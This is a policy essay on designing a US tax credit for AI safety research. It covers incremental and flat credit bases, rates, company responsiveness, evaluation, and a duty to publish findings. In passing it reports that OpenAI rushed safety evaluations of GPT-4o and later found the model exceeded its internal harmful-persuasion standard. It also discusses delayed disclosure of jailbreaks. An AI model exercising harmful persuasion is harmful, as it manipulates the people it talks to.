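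Economists noticed this problem soon after the United States adopted an incremental credit, which pays only for spending above a base. Hollander, Haurie and L'ecuyer (1985), in *Ratchet Effects and the Cost of Incremental Incentive Schemes*, compared the problem to Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. In their model, spending moves in cycles and the scheme can reduce performance. Richardson and Wilkie (1995), in *Incremental R&D Subsidies*, found that a company does best by either cycling around the level it would have chosen without a subsidy or increasing research in small steps. They also showed that a flat credit can encourage research more efficiently.

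In practice, few companies would hire and fire a research team every other year. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, notes that salaries of scientists and engineers make up at least half of research budgets, and that companies have a strong reason to keep spending steady. Spending on computing power is easier to shift. A developer that rents chips could move the cost of a large safety experiment into a different tax year by postponing it from December to January. Safety research that depends heavily on computing is therefore more exposed to this problem than most industrial research.

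### How the American credit changed

The United States has tried most of these designs. Its original 1981 credit paid 25 percent of research spending above a base, which was the average of the previous three years or half of the current year's spending, whichever was higher. The 50 percent minimum limited the credit for companies that increased their research spending quickly.

| Law | Credit rate | Base | Marginal rate at a 10 percent discount rate |
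|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 25% | Average of the previous three years | 4.3% |
| 1986 | 20% | The same | 3.4% |
| 1989 | 20% | Research as a share of sales in 1984–1988, times recent sales | 20%, or 10% if the minimum base applies |
| 2006 | 12% (optional) | Half the average of the previous three years | 7.0% |
| 2008 | 14% (optional) | The same | 8.2% |

Critics soon noticed that the credit's effective rate was far below 25 percent. Robert Eisner, Steven Albert and Martin Sullivan studied 592 companies from 1980 to 1982 and reported in 1984 that they had found no reliable evidence that the credit increased total research. According to Hall, they also seem to have been the first to point out that the effective rate could be negative. This could happen when a company owed no tax and so could not yet use the credit, but its research still raised its future base. In 1988 Rosanne Altshuler estimated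 that the average marginal rate in 1981 was only 1.3 percent, or 2.3 percent when companies were weighted by the size of their research budgets.

Hall later calculated rates for about 1,000 manufacturers a year. Weighted by research spending, the average was between 3.4 and 5.4 percent from 1981 to 1989. Each year, 18 to 31 percent of the companies had a negative rate, though their share of the research was smaller.

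Companies that had just grown quickly could face some of the worst rates. Suppose a company spent $10 million a year for three years, then tripled its spending to $30 million and grew slowly afterwards. In the $30 million year, each extra dollar raised the minimum base by 50 cents, so it earned only 12.5 cents of credit. That dollar also raised the base in each of the next three years, which reduced the company's later credits by 20.7 cents in present value. Overall, the credit made an extra dollar of research about 8 cents more expensive. An AI developer that expanded its safety team once and then held it steady would be in the same position.

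GAO's *The Research Tax Credit Has Stimulated Some Additional Research Spending* (1989) recommended a fixed base that would rise with the national economy. Congress took a related approach that year. It set each company's base by taking its research spending as a share of sales from 1984 to 1988, capped at 16 percent, and multiplying that share by its average sales over the previous four years. A company's current research spending therefore no longer raised its future base. Hall found no negative credit rates in 1990 and 1991, and the weighted average rose to about 11 percent.

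The new base, however, went out of date. By 1991, about 40 percent of Hall's companies were spending less than their base and had no incentive. Others had a base so low that the minimum base, half of their current spending, applied instead. GAO found that by 2005 this minimum applied to 71 percent of all claimants, and that more than half of their credit was for research they would have done anyway. Companies also had to prove what they had spent in the 1980s, and many no longer had the records.

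Congress added the simplified credit in 2006 so that companies could use recent spending as their base instead. GAO tested the new option on the past tax returns of about 100 large corporations. It estimated that the average marginal rate would fall from 7.4–8.3 percent to 5.6–6.3 percent, while the cost to the government would rise by 17 to 29 percent. The simplified credit helped companies that the old base had shut out, but it paid the other companies more while giving them less incentive to increase their research spending.

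GAO also looked at raising the new base from half the three-year average to three quarters or all of it. That would have excluded more of the research that companies were doing anyway, but given many more companies a negative rate. GAO instead recommended dropping the regular credit and adding a minimum base to the simplified one.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit, after four decades of adjustments, is no better at targeting extra research than a flat credit would be. It estimates that a flat credit of about 8.2 percent on all qualifying research would cost roughly the same and give the same incentive, without the need to calculate a base.

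### France's move to a flat credit

France introduced an incremental credit in 1983 and had dropped it entirely by 2008. Since then, companies have received 30 percent of their research spending up to €100 million a year and 5 percent of anything above that. According to DG Treasury's *Assessment of the 2008 Reform of the Research Tax Credit* (2021), claims rose from €1.8 billion in 2007 to €6.5 billion in 2018. The treasury's model also predicts that the reform will raise economic output by half a percentage point after 15 years.

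The French formula would be poorly suited to a large AI developer. A company that spends €200 million on research receives €35 million, or 17.5 percent of its spending, but only 5 percent of each additional euro it spends. The high rate goes to the part of its budget it would be least likely to cut. *What does it take for an R&D tax incentive policy to be effective?*, a study of the Dutch scheme, similarly found that the amount of money a flat credit wastes depends on how much research a company was already doing.

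There is little direct evidence on which kind of credit produces more research. In *Fiscal Incentives for Business R&D*, Laredo, Köhler and Rammer conclude that credits on total spending tend to produce more additional research, and that incremental credits do little in a recession, when few companies can increase their budgets. They add that credits on total spending cost more. Other reviews of the estimates, however, favor incremental credits. Bozio, Irac and Py, who studied the French reform, say that little is known about how the two compare.

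### When safety budgets grow quickly

Incremental credits were designed for companies whose research grows by a few percent a year. AI developers can double or triple their budgets in a year, so a base that depends on past spending excludes very little. If safety spending doubles every year, a base of half the average of the previous three years excludes only 15 percent of the current year's spending. If spending triples every year, it excludes 8 percent.

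Fast growth raises the cost of the credit without improving the incentive. The average credit on a dollar of spending follows the same formula as the marginal rate, except that the company's growth rate *g* takes the place of the discount rate:

average credit per dollar = *c* × [1 − *w*₁/(1 + *g*) − *w*₂/(1 + *g*)² − *w*₃/(1 + *g*)³]

When *g* equals *r*, the average credit and the marginal rate are the same, so the base saves the government nothing compared with a flat credit. When spending grows faster than the discount rate, the average is higher, and a flat credit would give the same incentive for less money. The table gives the cost of a 25 percent credit for a developer that spends $40 million this year:

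| Yearly growth in safety spending | Credit on the increase over last year | Credit above half the three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.0 million |
| 50 percent | $3.3 million | $7.7 million |
| 100 percent | $5.0 million | $8.5 million |
| 200 percent | $6.7 million | $9.2 million |
| Flat credit with the same marginal rate, at any growth rate | $0.9 million | $5.9 million |

If the developer's spending doubles every year, a credit on the increase costs $5 million, while a flat credit of 2.3 percent would provide the same incentive for $0.9 million. Under the rule in Haykel's example, the developer would pass the threshold anyway and receive the full $10 million. There seem to be no public year-by-year figures for any developer's safety spending, so it's hard to say how many are increasing it this fast.

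A base that depends on a company's own past spending also favors developers that neglected safety. Cowx, in *Bad breaks*, criticizes the existing credit for this, since it gives less to companies with consistently high research spending than to companies that are catching up. Under a credit for increased spending, a developer that raises its safety spending from $5 million to $20 million earns $3.75 million, while one that has spent $50 million a year for years earns nothing. Paying the first company more is reasonable if the only aim is additional research, but a developer that expects such a law has a reason to delay spending until it passes.

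### Bases tied to sales, total research or computing power

A base can also be a share of something that grows with the company, such as sales. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the Research Credit* explains that the 1989 base used sales and so rewarded companies for doing more research relative to their revenue. Sales are a poor guide for AI developers, because a laboratory with no product would have a base of zero, and a popular new chatbot could double a company's base without changing its research. Using a single share for every company would be even less accurate, since estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service show research ranging from 1.2 to 16.9 percent of sales across industries.

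Total research spending is a better measure because the aim is to change how developers divide their research budgets. Suppose the developer spends $40 million on safety research and $460 million on capability research, and the base is 6 percent of the $500 million total. The base is then $30 million, and a 25 percent credit on the $10 million above it is $2.5 million. An extra dollar of safety research raises the base by 6 cents, so it earns 23.5 cents. An extra dollar of capability research reduces the credit by 1.5 cents. Moving a dollar from capability to safety research leaves the total unchanged and earns the full 25 cents.

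Under this rule, a developer's current safety spending doesn't reduce its future credit, provided the law fixes the share in advance. The base also rises with the developer's research spending. If the developer doubled its capability research to $920 million, it would have to spend about $59 million on safety before earning any credit.

Choosing the share is the hard part. At 6 percent, a developer that devotes 1 percent of its research to safety would have to increase its safety research about sixfold before the credit began, so it would probably ignore the credit. A small company that does only safety research would earn the credit on 94 percent of its budget. Congress could instead use each company's own share from a period before anyone proposed the law, as it did with 1984 to 1988. That would come closer to what each company would have done anyway, but it would go out of date and would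 again give careful developers a higher base. The ten-year limit in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would at least keep such a base from lasting decades.

A third option is to base the credit on computing power. A developer would earn it once safety work took more than a set share of its chips' time. This measure doesn't change with the price of chips, and the threshold would rise as the company grew, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI promised its superalignment team. But a credit based on computing would ignore salaries, and some valuable safety research needs little computing. A developer might also run larger experiments than it needed to reach the threshold. Best-effort labels like Anthropic's would be weak evidence for a tax claim.

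Total research spending is the best of these bases, mainly because it includes spending on both people and chips. The existing research credit requires companies to add up much of that spending, though a safety credit would need a broader total that includes chips they own. If Congress can't agree on a share, a modest flat credit would be better than a credit with any base that changes with the company's own safety spending.

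### New companies, mergers and changing prices

A new company has no past spending, so it needs a special rule. If the base were last year's spending, a start-up that spent $5 million in each of its first two years would earn $1.25 million for the first and nothing for the second. The simplified credit pays new claimants 6 percent of all their research spending instead of 14 percent of spending above the base. The regular credit used 3 percent of sales as a start-up's assumed research spending for its first five years with both research and sales, then moved gradually to the company's actual percentage by the eleventh.

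If every new company starts with a base of zero, an established developer could set up a new subsidiary each year and move its safety team there. According to GAO, the original 1981 law treated companies under common control as one taxpayer so that a group could not earn more credit by moving research to members with a low base. A safety credit would need the same rule.

Mergers create a similar problem. Suppose the $40 million developer buys a company that spends $15 million on safety research. Together they spend $55 million, which looks like a $15 million increase although no new research has taken place. Under the rule in Haykel's example, the merged company would receive $13.75 million. The solution is to add the acquired company's past spending to the buyer's base. If a company sells only one of its laboratories, that laboratory's past spending is also subtracted from the seller's base.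 Section 41 has special rules for acquisitions, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the statute. But those rules might not apply if the developer hired all of the other company's researchers without buying the business. A base tied to total research spending is less vulnerable to this, because the new staff would also increase the total.

Price changes can also push a company over or under its base even if its research stays the same. Suppose the developer spends $28 million on salaries and $12 million on computing power. If the price of computing power falls by a third, the same research costs $36 million, and the developer falls below its $40 million base. To reach it, the developer would have to buy 50 percent more computing power or hire more people. If salaries rise by 20 percent instead, the same research costs $45.6 million, and the developer passes the base by paying the same people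 more.

The Treasury could address this by restating past spending in current prices, using one index for researchers' pay and another for computing power. With the cheaper chips, the developer's base would fall from $40 million to $36 million, and with the higher salaries it would rise to $45.6 million. GAO's 1989 idea of raising the base in line with the national economy would not solve the problem, because chip prices and AI researchers' pay can move very differently from prices in general. The index for computing power would need frequent updates and would have to measure the price of a given amount of computation, because a new chip may cost more than an old one and do several times as much work.

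## Setting the rate and estimating the extra research it buys

A tax credit's rate is meant to set how much the credit lowers the cost of safety research, but the actual reduction also depends on the form of the relief and how much tax the company owes. The amount of extra research depends on how strongly the company responds to the lower cost, and the evidence on that response is weakest for companies like the leading AI developers.

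### Credit or exemption

In Haykel's worked example, an imaginary developer called Matrix spends $40 million on research and has $10 million of its income exempted from tax. At a 21 percent tax rate, the exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of its research spending, while a $10 million tax credit would save it $10 million. To save Matrix as much as the credit, the exemption would have to cover $47.6 million of income, which is more than Matrix spends on the research.

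The credit would also reduce the cost of research much more than the exemption would. The exemption would lower the after-tax cost of $1 million of research from $790,000 to $737,500, a cut of 6.6 percent. The credit would lower it to $592,500, a cut of 25 percent, even though the company gives up part of its deduction. If Congress also let companies keep the whole deduction, the cost would fall to $540,000, a cut of 32 percent.

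Under the existing research credit, companies can keep the whole deduction and take a credit that is 21 percent smaller, which leaves them in the same position. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 90 percent of corporations claiming the credit chose this option in 2014. If Matrix did the same, its $10 million credit would appear on its tax return as $7.9 million.

### Who can use the money

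The table shows what four developers would save this year if each spent $40 million on qualifying research. It leaves out the effect of the smaller deduction.

| Developer's position | $10 million exemption | $10 million credit | $10 million refundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes $210 million in tax | $2.1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Owes $8.4 million in tax | $2.1 million | $6.3 million | $10 million |
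| Makes a loss | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Pays the 15 percent US minimum tax | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The limit on business credits lets the developer that owes $8.4 million cancel only about three quarters of its tax, so it carries the remaining $3.7 million of its credit into another year. The loss-making developer carries forward the whole $10 million. If it first owes tax in five years and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the credit is worth $6.2 million to it today, so its effective rate is 15.5 percent.

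A refundable credit avoids this delay. The OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), a study of company data from 21 countries, found that companies were nearly twice as responsive to tax incentives where those making a loss could get a refund. They were three times as responsive where they could use the incentive against payroll taxes, which companies owe even when they make no profit. Both options cost governments more.

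Congress could extend the payroll option from small start-ups to larger developers. In 2025 an employer's share of Social Security tax was 6.2 percent of the first $176,100 of each salary, or at most $10,918 per employee. A developer would need about 920 employees earning at least $176,100 to use up a $10 million credit in a year.

Haykel's other suggestion is to let loss-making developers transfer or trade their credits. A buyer would want a discount. If it paid 90 cents on the dollar for $10 million in credits, the developer would receive $9 million while the government would still lose $10 million. A refund wastes less, though members of Congress might find a cash payment to a rich AI company awkward to defend. Congress set a small precedent in 2008 and 2009, when it let corporations take limited refunds of old research credits if they gave up faster deductions for new equipment.

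The value of a safety credit also depends on whether a company can claim the general research credit for the same work, which Americans for Responsible Innovation left open. If the developer spending $40 million could claim both, it would get $12.8 million a year, and about 33 cents for an extra dollar of research. If it had to choose, it would give up the $2.8 million general credit for the $10 million safety credit, which would add only about 17 cents to what it gets for an extra dollar. Making companies choose seems better because the total subsidy would then be 25 percent, instead of 25 percent on top of a credit that few people can calculate. The estimates below assume that the developer gets no other credit.

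### Minimum taxes in 2026

Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, certain large corporations must pay a minimum tax of 15 percent of the profit they report in their financial statements. An exemption saves a company paying this minimum nothing, at least in the same year, because each dollar it takes off the ordinary tax adds a dollar of minimum tax. A business credit keeps its value because it can also reduce the minimum tax, within the three-quarters limit.

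A separate US minimum tax, known as BEAT, applies to certain large corporations that make deductible payments to foreign affiliates. Most business credits can increase the BEAT a company owes. *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (Tucker, Abdoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress permanently protected the research credit from this effect in 2025. A safety credit in its own section of the tax code would not get that protection automatically, so the legislation creating it would have to include it.

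Many other countries have adopted a 15 percent global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. If a multinational pays less than 15 percent in one country, another country may collect the difference. Suppose a company earns $100 million in the United States and owes $20 million in tax before a $10 million credit. A non-refundable credit counts as a tax cut, so the company's rate falls to 10 percent and another country could collect $5 million, leaving aside the allowances for payroll and equipment. A refundable credit can count as income instead, in which case the company's rate is $20 million on $110 million, or about 18 percent, and it owes no further tax.

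In May 2025 Cowx warned that these rules put the American research credit at a disadvantage. The danger is now much smaller. The OECD has since agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement that largely shields US multinationals from the rules, starting in 2026. Foreign companies with American laboratories remain exposed, but a second OECD rule is meant to protect credits that depend on real activity in a country, as the research credit does. Tucker and colleagues caution that OECD guidance is not law, so companies still have to check each country's rules.

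### How companies respond to research credits

Economists measure how research responds to its cost using the elasticity, the percentage increase in research for each 1 percent fall in cost. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10 percent fall in cost produces 10 percent more research.

Hall and van Reenen (1999), in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, reviewed studies from several countries and concluded that a dollar of tax credit produces about a dollar of research. Most economists had once thought that companies responded so weakly that only an enormous tax cut would make a difference. Hall and van Reenen called the state of knowledge imperfect, mainly because nobody can observe how much research a company would have done without the credit. Comparing companies with high and low credit rates doesn't solve this problem when the credit applies only to spending above a base amount,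 because a company's rate then depends partly on its own spending and it is hard to tell which caused which.

Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, dealt with this using confidential US tax returns from 1981 to 1991. Congress changed the credit several times in those years, and each change affected companies differently depending on their past spending. Rao used only the differences in credit rates that these changes in law created. When the cost of research fell by 10 percent, the average company's ratio of research spending to sales rose by 19.8 percent, an elasticity of about 2. Young companies later reversed nearly all of their increase, which suggests that the credit mostly changed when they did the research.

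*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) found a higher figure in Britain. In 2008 Britain raised the asset limit for its more generous research relief from €43 million to €86 million. The researchers compared companies whose assets were just below and just above the new limit in 2007, when few had any reason to adjust their size. Research cost about 27 percent less for companies eligible for the more generous relief.

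*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2022), a longer version of the paper, estimates a responsiveness of about 4 and rules out anything below 1.4. But patenting clearly increased only in industries where companies tend to hold little cash, so the relief seems to have worked largely by giving companies money for projects they already wanted to do. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying the result to companies of all sizes.

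Large companies seem to respond much less. The OECD found that a dollar of tax support produced $1.60 of extra research at small companies, $1.40 at medium-sized ones and only 40 cents at large ones. The underlying reason was how much research companies already did, rather than their size. Those that did a lot responded less, and large companies usually do a lot. Tax incentives also had over three times as much effect on experimental development, which applies existing knowledge to products, as on basic and applied research. This gap was widest at large companies. Leading AI developers are large companies with huge research budgets, and the safety work that most needs a subsidy is far from any product.

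However, Cowx found that reported research spending at the most research-intensive US public companies fell by 11.6 percent in 2022, the first year they had to spread their research deductions over five years. These were mostly large companies, and the change only delayed their tax savings. But it also gave them a reason to classify less of their spending as research, so part of the fall may have come from relabeling.

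Some of the measured response may also be research that moved from elsewhere. Rao cites a study of American states in which the research one state gained from its credit nearly matched what other states lost. If an American safety credit led a developer to move a team from London to San Francisco, safety research would increase in the US but not worldwide.

### What a 25 percent credit would add

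Let *S* be the developer's spending without the credit, *k* the credit rate and *e* its responsiveness. If the credit applies to all qualifying spending:

- extra research = *e* × *k* × *S*
- cost of the credit = *k* × (*S* + extra research)
- extra research per dollar of credit = *e* ÷ (1 + *e* × *k*)

With a responsiveness of 1, a 25 percent credit leads the developer spending $40 million to spend another $10 million. The government pays a quarter of the new $50 million total, or $12.5 million, so each dollar of credit buys 80 cents of extra research. With a responsiveness of 0.3, the developer adds $3 million and the credit costs $10.75 million, so each dollar buys 28 cents.

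| Responsiveness | Extra research | Cost of the credit | Extra research per dollar of credit | Change in what the developer itself pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $3 million | $10.75 million | $0.28 | −$7.75 million |
| 0.44 | $4.4 million | $11.1 million | $0.40 | −$6.7 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $12.5 million | $0.80 | −$2.5 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $15 million | $1.33 | +$5 million |
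| 4 | $40 million | $20 million | $2.00 | +$20 million |

The OECD's figure for large companies corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.44. The government also recovers about a fifth of the credit because the company deducts less. Counting that recovery would raise the 80 cents to about $1.01 and the 28 cents to 35 cents.

Administration adds to the cost, but Hall and van Reenen point out that most estimates ignore it. GAO found that the IRS audited almost 80 percent of the returns that claimed the research credit and cut the credits by about 20 percent on average. A company that expects the same treatment may plan on receiving only 20 percent from a 25 percent credit. Cowx found that the risk of IRS scrutiny discourages companies from claiming the credit and reduces their research.

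A credit can be worthwhile even if its yield is below one dollar. At a yield of 80 cents, the public benefits overall if each extra dollar of research brings other people at least $1.25 of benefit. At 28 cents, the benefit has to be at least $3.58. Research that helps prevent a disaster could easily exceed either amount, but Congress should still ask whether a grant or a legal requirement would produce the same research for less.

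The effect of a higher rate is harder to predict. The formulas above multiply responsiveness by the price cut, as the Congressional Research Service does. With a responsiveness of 1, a 50 percent credit would add $20 million of research at a cost of $30 million. If instead each further 1 percent fall in the remaining price added another 1 percent to research, halving the price would double the developer's research, adding $40 million at a cost of $40 million. With a 25 percent credit, the two estimates of added research are much closer, at $10 million and $13.3 million.

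Because specialists and chips are scarce, companies' response would probably weaken as the rate rose, which favors the lower estimate. Spillovers could justify a rate well above 25 percent, but starting at 25 percent and raising the rate if companies respond would cost less than starting at 50 percent and finding that they don't.

### Where the company's own money goes

Public money is fungible, meaning a company can use it to replace its own. Suppose a developer planned to spend $40 million on safety research and then receives a $10 million grant. It could cut its own contribution to $32 million and still report $42 million of safety research. The grant would have added only $2 million to safety research, and the developer could spend the other $8 million on anything, including a more powerful model.

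A credit works differently because the developer must spend its own money before it can claim, but it does not have to spend the tax saving on safety. With a responsiveness of 0.3, it does $43 million of safety research but pays only $32.25 million of the cost, which leaves it $7.75 million more for other purposes than it would have without the credit. Under a 25 percent credit, a company's own spending on safety, net of the credit, rises only if its responsiveness is above 1.33.

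Whether this money ends up in capability research depends on how easily the company can raise funds. A start-up that is short of cash might use it to hire capability researchers. A developer that can already pay for every project it thinks worthwhile would probably keep the money as profit, which wastes public funds but doesn't make AI more dangerous.

A grant agreement could require the recipient to keep up its own spending, but someone would then have to judge what it would have spent without the grant. For a tax credit, counting only spending above a base reduces the subsidy for research that would have happened anyway, though tying the base to past spending has drawbacks.

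### Whether the credit can change a large developer's choices

Ten million dollars is very little to the largest developers. It would have covered about four hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

Arbel's answer, that the credit is meant to change how a developer divides its money, is correct but incomplete. Suppose a developer has divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much to it as the last dollar spent on capability. A 25 percent credit cuts the cost of a dollar of safety research to 75 cents, so the developer gains by moving money to safety until the last dollar spent there is worth three quarters as much as the last dollar spent on capability. The calculation is the same for a budget of $40 million or $4 billion.

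Rao's study offers some support for the kind of reallocation that Arbel expects. When the research credit became more generous, companies increased the share of their research that qualified for it. Purely domestic companies did this more than multinationals, so the increase did not come simply from bringing foreign research home. However, the finding comes from only 203 yearly observations of companies, and some of the shift could have been relabelling.

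The argument shows the direction of the credit's effect, though, and little about its size. A shortage of cash probably explains the strong British response, but Arbel says AI developers have all the money they need. If so, the much lower estimates for large companies are the ones to use.

The price cut must also reach the person who decides how much to spend on research. A research director with a fixed budget may never see a tax saving that appears in the company's accounts months later. A developer could solve this by charging its safety team's budget 75 cents for each dollar the team spends, but tax law wouldn't normally require that.

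The shortage of chips weakens the credit further. If a developer pays $1 for an hour of chip time but values that hour at $3 in capability research, a 25 percent credit saves it 25 cents, about 8 percent of what it gives up by using the hour for safety research.

Sometimes the scarce resource is time. Haykel mentions reports that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluations of the model GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors, and that the company later found the model had exceeded its internal standard for harmful persuasion. A credit would have made the evaluations cheaper, but it would not have reduced what OpenAI stood to lose by launching late.

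Even with a strong response, most of the imbalance between capability and safety spending would remain. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. If the $40 million developer spends 50 times as much on capability as on safety, a responsiveness of 1 would reduce the ratio from 50 to 40, and a responsiveness of 0.3 would reduce it to about 47.

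Nobody has measured how strongly AI safety research responds to a subsidy. For the largest developers, a response of 0.3 looks like a more sensible planning assumption than 1. Smaller companies that specialise in safety could respond much more, provided the credit is refundable.

### Measuring the result with only a few companies

An evaluation of a safety credit would have very few companies to study. Suppose five developers qualify for the credit and five similar ones don't. Safety budgets grow unevenly for many reasons, so suppose also that growth rates within each group have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The difference between the two groups' average growth would then have a margin of error of more than 60 points, and the evaluation couldn't distinguish a 10 or even 25 percent increase in spending from chance.

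Congress could improve the records from before the credit by requiring developers to report the staff time and computing power they use for safety, project by project, for at least a year before the first claims. Anthropic's public estimate covers one week, which is too short to show a trend. The reports would have to use the law's definitions, because otherwise spending could appear to jump when only the labels had changed. These records would be more trustworthy under a flat credit than under a credit with a base, since a company couldn't increase its payment by understating its past research.

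Finding a comparison group is harder if every large American developer qualifies, because foreign developers face different laws and chip supplies. Comparing fields of research within the same company may be more useful. Of the eight fields that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists, Congress could let four, chosen by lot, qualify in the first year and the other four two years later. Ten developers would then provide 80 combinations of company and field, although research in different fields at the same company would tend to rise and fall together.

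This design could exaggerate the effect if developers moved staff from the fields subsidized later to those subsidized first. A developer that moved $1 million of spending this way would widen the gap between the two groups by $2 million without doing any more safety research. The evaluators would have to check each company's total safety spending as well. Some useful work would also get no subsidy for two years.

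Spending is an incomplete measure of research because it also rises when researchers get a pay increase. Research hours and computing power are better measures of how much work a company did, but they don't show how good the work was. The British researchers used patents to judge quality. Companies could get the relief without patents, so they had no reason to file them for show. The researchers gave more weight to patents that companies filed in several countries or that later inventors cited. They also found that, in small technical fields, the extra research increased patenting by other companies about 40 percent as much as it increased patenting by the company that did the research.

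An evaluator could record whether outside teams reproduced a finding and whether other developers adopted the method. Most safety research would probably not appear in patents, and counting papers would be a mistake because a company could split one result into five papers.

The timing of the review matters as much as the measures. The usual tax statistics would arrive too late even for the ten-year review that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service had to use 2014 figures for the total research credits companies claimed. AI is also taking over research work so quickly that the kinds of research worth subsidising could change completely before a ten-year review began.

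A first review after two years would be more useful. Developers would report their hours and computing power every quarter so that reviewers didn't have to wait for tax returns. Two years is long enough to see whether developers moved people and chips to the research, though it may be too short to see whether the research succeeded. If the credit is guaranteed only for a short time, companies may not start long projects because they expect it to disappear, and Rao notes that such uncertainty could change how they respond. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing each project its starting rate for up to four years, while remaining free to change the rate for new projects.

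## Requiring companies to publish what they find

To claim the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company would have to publish what its research found. Publication lets other developers use methods the public helped pay for, and this spillover is the main reason for the subsidy. It also lets outsiders check whether the research was worthwhile. Haykel calls publication a "straightforward means for third-party assessment" of the credit.

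For that to work, outsiders must know which research the credit paid for. US law generally forbids the IRS to reveal what is on a company's tax return, so a company could claim millions, publish nothing and escape notice. The law creating the credit should therefore make each company publish a list of the projects in its claim, with the findings from each.

### What publication costs the company

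A company that publishes a method loses exclusive use of it. Arbel observes that if safety attracts customers, companies have a commercial reason to keep their advances secret. Publication can also raise the subsidy a company needs. If a $1 million project would earn its developer $600,000, a 50 percent subsidy would make it worthwhile. If rivals copied the published method and cut those earnings to $400,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 60 percent.

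A 25 percent credit on a $1 million project is worth $197,500 after the company reduces its deduction. If keeping the finding secret is worth more than that, the company will forgo the credit. It may also start more projects whose results no rival would want to copy, and some of those results would also be useless to the public.

Forcing companies to publish everything could make this worse. Suppose the developer that spends $40 million a year runs 40 projects of $1 million each. Keeping the results secret is worth nothing for 30 of them, $150,000 each for eight, and $5 million each for the other two. If the developer can leave projects out of its claim, it leaves out those two, claims the credit for the other 38, and publishes their results. If it must publish all 40 to claim anything, it would give up secrets worth $11.2 million for a credit worth $7.9 million, so it doesn't claim. The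 proposal doesn't say whether a company could leave projects out.

### What AI companies publish now

The large developers already publish a good deal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI from leading companies between 2020 and March 2025, averaging about 78 citations each. By total citations, the companies were even more dominant in research on safety and reliability.

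It is much harder to learn what companies withhold than what they publish, because surveys such as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) can count only published work. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work that showed weaker performance by its own models and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A safety credit should lead companies to publish results like these.

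Companies also publish safety claims without the material needed to check them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests but withholds the requests and the instructions given to the people who rated the answers. When outside testers report that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons, the developer almost never publishes the test procedure or the reasons for its danger threshold.

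*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, but only one met the study's test for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 percent.

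Some developers now show outsiders information they don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its conclusions, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. This gives the public a better check on the company, but it doesn't give other developers the company's safety methods.

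### What to release, and when

Other researchers may need a company's code and data, as well as its paper, to repeat an experiment. If a developer publishes a way of training models to resist manipulation but leaves out the training examples and settings, a competitor could spend months trying to reconstruct them. The law should require a full description of the method, the code for the experiment and enough data to run it again. It shouldn't require the model itself, which may be the company's main asset and may be dangerous to release. The company could demonstrate the method on a public model instead.

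The duty should cover failed experiments too, because companies otherwise tend to publish only their successes. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 registered antidepressant trials with the medical literature. Of the 38 trials the FDA considered positive, 37 appeared in journals. The other 36 included 22 that were never published and 11 that were published in a way that made the result look positive. A page or two on what the researchers tried and what happened would be enough to save others from repeating a failed safety experiment.

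Americans for Responsible Innovation sets no deadline for publishing findings. Companies will often claim the credit before a project has produced anything to publish, so the IRS could pay it on time and take it back if the findings didn't appear within six months of the project's end. A longer wait would waste much of the findings' value. If a method is useful for two years before models change too much, a one-year delay wastes half of that time. Six months should be long enough to file a patent application, which in most countries an inventor must do before publishing.

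Someone must enforce the publication deadline. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. The government had not fined anyone when Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of 4,209 trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64 percent.

### Findings that could do harm

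Some safety research is dangerous to publish in full. A new jailbreak may work on several companies' models until they fix the weakness, and a test of whether a model can help design a virus may contain useful instructions for designing one. The right form of release depends on the danger:

| Form of release | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Safeguards, failed experiments and harmless tests | Attackers and capability researchers can use the findings too |
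| Publication after a delay | Jailbreaks and other flaws that developers can fix | Honest researchers also have to wait, and some flaws have no fix |
| Sharing among developers and government institutes | Details that would help someone make a weapon | Most university researchers and small companies get nothing |
| Public summary, with the evidence shown only to a government institute | Tests that reveal how to attack an unreleased model | Other developers learn the conclusion but not the method |

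Software security researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. The same delay would suit most jailbreaks. Instructions for making a biological virus would be just as dangerous after 90 days, so they should be shared only with a restricted group.

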